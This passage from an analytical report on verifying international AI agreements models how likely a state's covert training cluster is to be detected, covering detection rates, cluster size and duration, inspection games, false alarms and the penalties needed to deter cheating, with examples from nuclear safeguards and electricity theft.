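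The supplement's estimate assumes that both sides are competent and that the US gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion. It describes how much a cheater could acquire before the evidence became clear, so it measures exposure during set-up, not a yearly detection rate for the finished cluster. In an online discussion, one of the scenario's authors thought that a verifier would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new technology such as lie detectors, but was less sure of this than if the verifier had such technology.

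The scenario's covert project also makes slow progress, which lengthens its exposure. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. The covert project has about 200 times less compute than the world's open AI research. If every tenfold cut slowed progress by the same factor, a 200-fold cut would slow it about 60 times, or 18 to 120 times across the interval. This extrapolates well beyond a tenfold cut, but it shows why the covert project needs more than a decade. Over ten years, a detection rate of 0.05 a year gives a 39% chance of discovery, and 0.2 a year gives 86%.

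The authors think further work could significantly improve the covert-project analysis. One of their open questions is whether governments or companies could do anything soon to make such projects much less viable. In the discussion of the scenario's release, an AI Futures Project author considered a secret project with 100,000 chips during a long halt to AI development. The group has a model of secret sites for such situations, but the author did not think the outcome was obvious.

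A commenter in the same discussion was more optimistic, putting the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70%. The commenter was imagining a world that had already dismantled its chip factories and where governments would take violations very seriously. A 70% chance of detection over ten years corresponds to a rate of 0.12 a year, and over five years to 0.24 a year. The commenter also believed that most chips would fail after about five years of use, which would rule out the longest runs unless the operator had replacements.

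Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the opposite concern, that a defector could move too fast for detection to matter. Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres and publishing new algorithms while forbidding their most dangerous uses. Forethought argues that a project which secretly broke these rules could reach superintelligence within a week. A detection rate of 0.2 a year gives a 0.4% chance of detection in that week. A 50% chance would require a rate of about 36 a year, which is realistic only at data centres where the verifier already has instruments.

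Estimates of the detection rate for a slower hidden cluster are also very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten consider public information a poor guide to what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. Gan's model of a pause uses a rate of 3.2% a month, or 0.38 a year. The illustrative rate of 0.2 a year is well within the range of these judgements and the nuclear estimates, but so are rates several times lower.

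### When clues accumulate

The model's detection rate is also constant throughout a run, but discoveries often build up from several clues. In the Syrian case, US officials described reports of nuclear cooperation with North Korea, then an unexplained building in satellite images, and finally photographs taken inside it. If a verifier needs more than one clue and keeps the earlier ones, the detection rate starts low and rises.

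Suppose that clues arrive at random at 0.6 a year, whatever the cluster's size, and that the verifier acts on the second. If x is the expected number of clues during the run, the chance of detection is:

1 − e^(−x)(1 + x)

The next table compares this with a constant detection rate of 0.2 a year. Both sets of figures are illustrative. For a two-year run, the clue rate gives almost the same result as the constant rate.

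| Duration | Chance of detection, constant rate | Chance of detection, two clues needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 10% | 4% |
| 2 years | 33% | 34% |
| 4 years | 55% | 69% |
| 8 years | 80% | 95% |

Accumulating clues favour short runs if they come from sources that don't depend on cluster size, such as the research team. If the clue rate is instead proportional to the number of chips, the expected number of clues is the same for every cluster size, so accumulation favours neither short nor long runs.

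In the earlier result, small clusters were safer because two clues had to occur within the same short period, so doubling the cluster quadrupled the detection rate. Small clusters lose this advantage if the verifier keeps its clues and can connect them years later. Good record-keeping may therefore help detect small, slow runs as much as a new sensor would.

The clues also have to be independent of each other and distinguishable from noise. Parshall considered combining evidence from many hours of grid power readings, but notes that this helps only if false alarms are independent and their rate is known. The available data did not establish either condition.

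### When some cheaters hide better than others

Cheaters differ in skill, and a verifier can't tell in advance how well a particular run is hidden. The verifier finds the poorly hidden runs first. The remaining runs are mostly well hidden, so the observed detection rate falls over time even if each run's own rate stays constant.

For example, suppose that half of all covert runs are poorly hidden, with a detection rate of 0.5 a year, and half are well hidden, with a rate of 0.05. The average rate at the start is 0.275 a year. The table compares this mixture with a constant rate of 0.275.

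| Time since start | Detection rate among runs still hidden | Share detected, mixture | Share detected, constant rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 0.25 a year | 12% | 13% |
| 2 years | 0.18 a year | 36% | 42% |
| 4 years | 0.11 a year | 52% | 67% |
| 8 years | 0.06 a year | 66% | 89% |

A constant detection rate is a reasonable approximation for runs of up to two years. For an eight-year run, it implies that the operator has an 11% chance of escaping detection, but the true average is 34%. A verifier that estimates the rate from early discoveries will therefore overestimate its chance of finding long runs.

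Detected runs are also a poor guide to undetected ones. In this example, 87% of the runs detected within two years are poorly hidden, although only half of all runs are. A verifier that learns its methods from detected runs may get better at finding other poorly hidden ones.

Differences in skill make long runs less risky than the constant-rate model implies, but they don't necessarily change which cluster size gives the best chance of escape. If skill multiplies the detection rate by the same factor at every cluster size, the best size is the same for skilled and unskilled cheaters. Using a smaller cluster for longer still reduces the chance of escape, though by less than the model implies, so a cheater with only a few chips has more reason to go ahead.

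A cheater that doesn't know how well its run is hidden can also learn from not being caught. At the start, the chance that the run is well hidden is 50%. After four years without discovery, that chance is 86%, and the risk of discovery falls with each further year, so the verifier is unlikely to make a cheater stop after that long.

### When signals fail together

Adding the detection rates of different signals assumes the signals are independent. Teague and colleagues recommend combining methods so that each makes up for another's weaknesses. This works best if the methods fail for different reasons, but a government that controls its utilities, customs service and police could weaken several methods at once.

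Suppose three methods each have a 50% chance of being useless against a particular cheater, and each has a detection rate of 0.1 a year when it works. If they fail independently, the chance of detection is 25% for a two-year run and 62% for an eight-year run. If instead all three work or all three fail, the chances are 23% and 45%.

The shared weakness lowers the chance of detection only slightly over two years but substantially over eight, so it favours long runs. If all the verifier's methods fail against the same half of cheaters, it can never detect more than the other half, however long it waits. If the methods fail independently, the limit is seven in eight. A verifier concerned about slow runs should therefore include at least one source of evidence that the suspected government doesn't control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists several, including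 spies, whistleblowers and intercepted communications.

One signal can also make another more likely to be noticed, which helps the verifier. An informant's report may lead analysts to look again at satellite images of one town, where they are then more likely to find something. The detection rate therefore jumps after the first clue. This favours short runs when the first clue comes from a source such as an informant, whose reports don't depend much on cluster size, because a long run gives that clue more time to appear.

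### When methods of detection improve

The British Columbia case shows how suddenly a new instrument can change the detection rate. Suppose a cluster faces a rate of 0.2 a year, and the rate rises fivefold after the first year, as it may have done for the cannabis farms. A two-year run would have a 70% chance of detection instead of 33%. A six-month run that started at the same time would finish before the change, so its chance would stay at 10%.

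Detection that improves over time therefore favours short runs and gives cheaters a reason to start early. It is especially dangerous for an operator with a finished building, because changing the design would require new construction that could itself attract attention.

Members of the AI Futures Project expect improvements of this kind to be decisive. Their scenario assumes that by 2040 there will be reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a facility without exposing its other secrets. They say they would then be very confident that no covert project existed. Neither technology is available in the required form today, and the group would like research on both to be accelerated.

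Concealment can improve too. Allison and Herzog model the effect of AI speeding up the technology that helps secret nuclear programmes. If that technology doubles about every two years, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is 0.26, which means a 23% chance of at least one. If it doubles every seven months, these figures rise to 0.40 and 33%. They also consider sudden improvements in detection, such as networks of infrared satellites or AI-assisted monitoring. If concealment improves faster than detection and operators can upgrade existing sites, the detection rate falls during a run, which favours long runs.

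### When false alarms exceed the capacity to check them

Every detection method produces false alarms that somebody has to check. Parshall examined detectors that search power-line measurements for a training cluster's rhythm or for the moment it switches on. If each of the roughly 200,000 lines leaving American substations raised one false alarm a day, there would be about six million a month. Inspectors making 30,000 visits a year, as many as America's workplace safety agency makes, could follow up only one alarm in every 2,400.

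Choosing among those alarms at random would be no better than choosing lines at random, unless a hidden cluster made its line raise alarms more often than others. Parshall calculates that the false-alarm rate would have to be about ten million times lower to keep the national total to one false alarm a month.

In a 120-hour test on recordings from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a standard statistical method for setting the alarm threshold predicted 0.12 hours with false alarms, but the actual number was between 37 and 110, depending on the settings. The method assumes that background noise has the same character at all hours. The noise in fact changed from hour to hour, and a constant rate was a poor assumption for the false alarms as well.

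Requiring alarms on two meters at once would help less than it seems. On the Caltech campus, sudden load changes on neighbouring building meters coincided 1,773 times in a week, compared with the 995 expected if the changes were independent.

The effect on the cheater's choice depends on how the verifier handles the excess. If it raises the threshold for an alarm, the detection rate falls most for the weakest signals, which favours small clusters and long runs. If it keeps the threshold low and lets cases queue, the queue acts like a slow response and favours short runs. With a six-month backlog, inspectors would arrive too late to catch any six-month run, but would still have 18 months to catch a two-year run.

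Checking an alarm also takes judgement. Algorism, in an essay drafted with the help of AI systems, points out that under Plan A somebody must decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. Officials who fear a diplomatic crisis, or who want the agreement to succeed, may prefer the innocent explanation. Each time they wrongly accept it, the operator gains time. This helps slow runs the most, since a fast run may finish before anyone decides.

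## How much detection is needed to deter cheating at every cluster size?

A verifier can deter covert runs without catching every one, as long as detection is likely enough that a state or company decides not to start. The detection probability needed depends on what the cheater would gain from an undetected run and lose from a detected one.

### The deterrence condition

Parshall uses a rule from *Compliance Quantified* (1996), a textbook on verification by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. A rational party cheats only if the chance of detection times the penalty is smaller than the chance of escaping times the gain. Rearranging this, cheating pays only if:

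chance of detection < gain / (gain + penalty)

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the penalty equals the gain, and a 10% chance is enough if the penalty is nine times the gain. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for arms control in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), and a similar one for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, so checking 5% of passengers would deter fare dodging if the fine were 20 times the fare.

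Between states, the penalty may be just the loss of the agreement. Gan's example uses illustrative values for each country of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that its rival never answers, and 1.0 for an open race. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if detected, because the rival restarts its own programme. Detection deters cheating if its probability is above 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The threat to restart must also be believable, which it is here because an open race is worth more to the rival (1.0) than waiting while the cheater advances (0.6).

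Deterring a cheater takes much less detection than reliably stopping one. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. That is about 3.5 times the most that Gan's two countries would pay for.

The rule also assumes that detection stops the run. If the response comes too late and the cheater keeps the finished model, it keeps the gain even if it is caught, so detection only adds the penalty. To deter cheating, the chance of detection then has to exceed the gain divided by the penalty. A penalty smaller than the gain would not deter cheating even if detection were certain.

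### The safest size sets the standard

The cheater chooses the cluster size, so the verifier has to meet the deterrence condition at the size where detection is least likely. The running example uses β = 2, a baseline rate of 0.1 a year, and a size-dependent rate of 0.1 a year at 20,000 chips. The lowest chance of detection is then 33%, so the penalty must be slightly more than twice the gain.

A penalty based on the average chance of detection would be too small to deter cheating at every cluster size. The average across the five cluster sizes in the next table is 45%, which suggests that a penalty of 1.2 times the gain would be enough. But even at 1.5 times the gain, cheating would be worthwhile with any cluster between about 9,700 and 41,000 chips.

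Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a whole verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance on the route where detection is weakest, because a rational cheater will look for that route. They note that this route may be unattractive for other reasons, such as cost, and that a cheater might combine smaller violations across several routes.

Speed is one such reason, since a late model is worth less. The table gives the penalty needed to deter cheating at each cluster size, as a multiple of what the model would be worth if ready immediately. The last column assumes the model's value falls at a continuous rate of 0.49 a year, the rate Parshall uses for a strict agreement. The penalties are calculated from illustrative detection rates.

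| H100 chips (N) | Duration | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, constant value | Penalty needed, falling value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 57% | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 39% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 33% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 39% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 57% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the model's value falls over time, runs on about 33,000 chips are the hardest to deter, even though a cluster of that size is more likely to be found than one with 20,000. A penalty about equal to the model's initial value would deter runs of every size.

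### Dividing the verifier's effort

The verifier has to build its detection methods before it knows what it is looking for, and the cheater can then choose the cluster size that suits those methods. For β = 2, the cumulative hazard is:

Λ = W × (λ0/N + bN)

The cheater's best size is N* = √(λ0/b). At that size, λ0/N and bN both equal √(λ0b), so the lowest hazard the cheater can achieve is:

Λ = 2W√(λ0b)

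In the example, this is 2 × 40,000 × √(0.1 × 2.5 × 10^(−10)), or 0.4, which gives the 33% chance of detection.

Doubling either rate multiplies the hazard by √2, to 0.57, and raises the chance of detection to 43%. If the verifier doubles the baseline rate, for example by rewarding whistleblowers, the cheater switches to about 28,000 chips and finishes in 17 months. If it doubles the size-dependent rate, for example by monitoring shared power lines, the cheater switches to about 14,000 chips and finishes in 34 months.

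The formula multiplies the two rates, so neglecting one wastes the money spent on the other. If either rate were zero, the cheater could bring the hazard close to zero with a tiny, slow cluster or a huge, fast one, however good the verifier's other method was.

Suppose each rate is proportional to the money spent on it. The product of two amounts with a fixed total is largest when they are equal, so the verifier should divide its budget equally, even if one method costs ten times as much as the other for the same amount of detection. For other exponents above 1, size-dependent methods should get 1/β of the budget, which is a third at β = 3 and 91% at β = 1.1. In practice, some leaks happen without any spending and returns diminish at different speeds, so this split is only a starting point.

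A verifier can raise its chance of detecting cheating by hiding how it divided its budget. In the earlier examples, quadrupling one rate gives a 55% chance of detection if the cheater adjusts its cluster size and 63% if it stays at 20,000 chips. If the cheater knows that the verifier quadrupled one rate, but thinks either rate is equally likely to be the one, its best size is still 20,000 chips, so the chance of detection is 63%.

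### Timing and surprise

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied a related problem called the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources chooses when to look and a violator chooses when to cheat.

Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, considers a site that gets a thorough check at the end of every year and one extra visit during the year. The violator wants to go undetected for as long as possible. If the extra visit always falls on a known date, the violator can cheat from the first day of the year until the visit, or from just after the visit until the final check, and one of these periods must be at least six months.

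A random date cuts the violator's expected time undetected to 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months. With time t measured as a fraction of the year, the best schedule gives this probability that the visit has taken place by time t:

−ln(1 − t)

The cumulative chance of a visit reaches 100% at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 7.6 months, and the inspector never visits after that. Until then, the chance of a visit on any given day gradually rises to 2.7 times its starting level.

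The rising chance of a visit makes every starting date in this period equally good for the violator. A violator who waits another day always loses a day of undetected activity, but if the inspector comes that day, the violator can start afterwards and be safe for the rest of the year. That benefit shrinks as the year runs out, so the chance of a visit has to grow to offset the lost day. A violator who starts after 7.6 months has less than 4.4 months left, so starting that late is no better than starting earlier.

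Inspectors don't need complete freedom to choose the date. The expected time undetected is 37% of the year if they can choose any date, 39% if they can choose among only 12 dates, and 46% if they can choose among only three.

Avenhaus adds a penalty to the same model and assumes that the violator's gain grows with the time undetected. If the violator can see when the visit happens, the penalty has to exceed half the gain from a full undetected year. If the violator cannot see it, a penalty of 37% of that gain is enough. Remote checks, such as analysing meter records or satellite images, have this advantage because a site's operator does not know when somebody is looking. The advantage is smaller when checks are unreliable. If each visit misses half of all violations, Avenhaus's formulas give a penalty of 67% for a visible visit and 61% for a hidden one.

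A training run does not fit this model exactly, because a partly trained AI is worth little. A run of just under six months could start after a midyear visit and finish before the final check. *Timely inspection and deterrence* handles such cases with a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected without defeating the purpose of the agreement. For a covert run, the critical time is the run's duration minus the time needed to respond. If the response takes three months, the critical time is 21 months for a cluster of 20,000 chips but only three months for one of 80,000, so annual checks could be adequate for the smaller cluster and useless for the larger one.

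*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, while the other side counts the visits. If the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules until the visits run out, then cheats. The commitment is essential because an inspector who expects compliance has little reason to keep visiting.

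An annual quota, such as the 18 visits the US and Russia allowed each other, could have this weakness late in the year. Von Stengel suggests a treaty could instead fix the average frequency of visits and time them with a public randomising device, so that neither side ever knows that the last visit has taken place.

### Comparing the verifier's options

Different detection methods make different cluster sizes unattractive. The next table uses the β = 2 example and includes set-up exposure, at a hazard of 0.1 per 20,000 chips acquired. Challenge inspections let inspectors visit any site at short notice, and the table assumes they choose sites at random. All the rates are illustrative, and the results are calculated from them.

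| Improvement | Sizes it affects most | Chance of detection at best size | Best size (N*) | Duration |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 39% | 16,000 | 2.4 years |
| Whistleblower rewards double the baseline rate | Small and slow | 50% | 23,000 | 1.7 years |
| Challenge inspections add 0.1 a year at 20,000 chips, in proportion to size | All equally | 50% | 16,000 | 2.4 years |
| Monitoring of shared power lines doubles the size-dependent rate | Large | 47% | 13,000 | 3.2 years |
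| Chip tracking doubles the set-up hazard per chip | Large and newly acquired | 43% | 14,000 | 2.8 years |
| All four | All | 69% | 16,000 | 2.4 years |

With all four improvements, a penalty of 0.44 times the gain from cheating would be enough to deter it, compared with 1.6 times without them. Whistleblower rewards do well because they are the only measure in the table aimed at small, slow runs, while power monitoring and chip tracking partly duplicate each other. The comparison ignores cost, which could easily change the ranking.

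Chip tracking has the smallest effect in the table but probably the most room to improve. A complete register could raise the set-up hazard for new chips many times over.

Grid data can also deter cheating with small clusters, because checking customers' own meters is more like raising the baseline than like monitoring power lines. Challenge inspections are more useful than they appear in the table if inspectors use them to follow up tips from the other methods.

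A faster response mainly affects very large clusters. Cutting the response time from three months to one triples the number of chips needed to finish training before the verifier responds, from 160,000 to 480,000. If the verifier can act on what it learns during set-up, the chance of detection while acquiring the chips rises from 55% to 91%. For a 20,000-chip cluster, the faster response only extends the time the verifier has to detect the run from 21 months to 23.

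Lower registration limits work against runs spread over many sites. Reducing the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight would double the number of sites a cheater would need to stay below it, and the number of people who might talk. It would do little about a single hidden cluster of 20,000 chips, which already breaks the rule. It would also affect many legitimate users, since one standard server with eight B200 chips already exceeds the limit of 16.

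### Intrusive checks

Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their draft agreement could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns may limit verification before technical constraints do.

In Gan's model, a country accepts monitoring only if the monitoring costs it less than it gains from the agreement. This limits the chance of detecting cheating within 12 months to about 49%, while deterrence requires 32%. Doubling the cost of monitoring would make the agreement impossible from the start. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the stronger one, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would accept.

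These costs cover only resources. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model leaves out this security risk.

The main reply is that inspectors can deter cheating without access to everything. Each visit is more effective if it is a surprise, and a 40% or 50% chance of detection may be enough. Parshall adds that within the US, searches of commercial customers face less legal scrutiny than searches of homes, and authorities can use administrative warrants. These US rules do not give foreign inspectors any right of access.

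### False accusations

False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish those who comply. In Avenhaus's model, if an honest party faces a probability α of a false alarm that costs it f, the chance of detection has to exceed:

(gain + αf) / (gain + penalty)

Suppose the penalty is twice the gain, so the threshold without false alarms is 33%. A 10% chance of a false alarm that causes a loss half the size of the gain raises the threshold only to 35%. But a 50% chance of a false alarm that causes a loss as large as the gain raises it to 50%.

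A verifier can therefore tolerate a fair number of false alarms if each one is easy to resolve. At declared data centres, for example, one of the tests in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* raised two false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent runs after a day of monitoring. A verifier that restarted this test each day at 500 facilities would expect one false alarm every two days on average. It could settle most of them with a confidential request for more data. Making a public accusation each time would soon make the agreement unpopular with those who obey it.

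### Gains too large to deter

Some leaders may believe that winning the AI race would give them lasting dominance, or that losing it would threaten their country's survival. The deterrence condition then requires a very high chance of detection. In terms of the cumulative hazard, it is:

Λ ≥ ln(1 + gain/penalty)

The next table applies this to the running example without set-up exposure. The last column gives the factor by which the verifier would have to multiply both the baseline and the size-dependent rate.

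| Gain as a multiple of the penalty | Chance of detection needed | Increase in both rates |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 33% | Almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 9 | 90% | 5.8 times |
| 19 | 95% | 7.5 times |
| 99 | 99% | 11.5 times |

According to Allison and Herzog, nuclear safeguards standards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. That would deter a state that valued the diversion at up to nine times the penalty. Parshall's 95% target would deter cheaters whose gain is up to 19 times the penalty. Raising that target to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections but deters cheaters who value the model five times as highly. The required effort therefore grows slowly with the gain. If only one of the two rates can improve, however, the factors in the last column have to be squared.

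The verifier can also try to reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) answers the objection that states would have too much incentive to defect by arguing that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers the expected value of defecting. A defector also loses more by abandoning the agreement if the agreement substantially reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

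Neither argument persuades a leader who does not believe in the catastrophe or thinks that even a small lead would be decisive. The verifier has to be able to stop such a leader's run. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on sanctions and other standard pressure, but allows the parties to disrupt dangerous AI development if necessary. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how to respond to a detection or what kind of response would deter cheating.

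### Leaders who misjudge their chances

Parshall argues that the detection target should depend on how the cheater sees the risks and rewards. A leader who believes that a 33% chance of detection is only 15% would have to expect a penalty of almost six times the gain to be deterred, rather than twice the gain. A leader could make an error that large because they trust their staff to be loyal or because their advisers do not want to report bad news.

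Electricity theft in British Columbia shows that weak enforcement may not deter an offence even when it is common and its risks are familiar. Parshall estimated that before smart meters, the utility caught perhaps a tenth of the cannabis farms that stole power each year. The amount stolen rose from 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 to 850 in 2011.

A verifier can correct some misjudgements by showing what it can do. It could publish the number of inspections it makes, commit in advance to a random schedule, or have a neutral party set up a test cluster and announce how long the search took. But a cheater may also learn from each demonstration which methods to avoid. The example with the hidden budget suggests a compromise, in which the verifier makes the overall chance of detection as public as possible but keeps secret how much of it comes from informants, power data or satellites.
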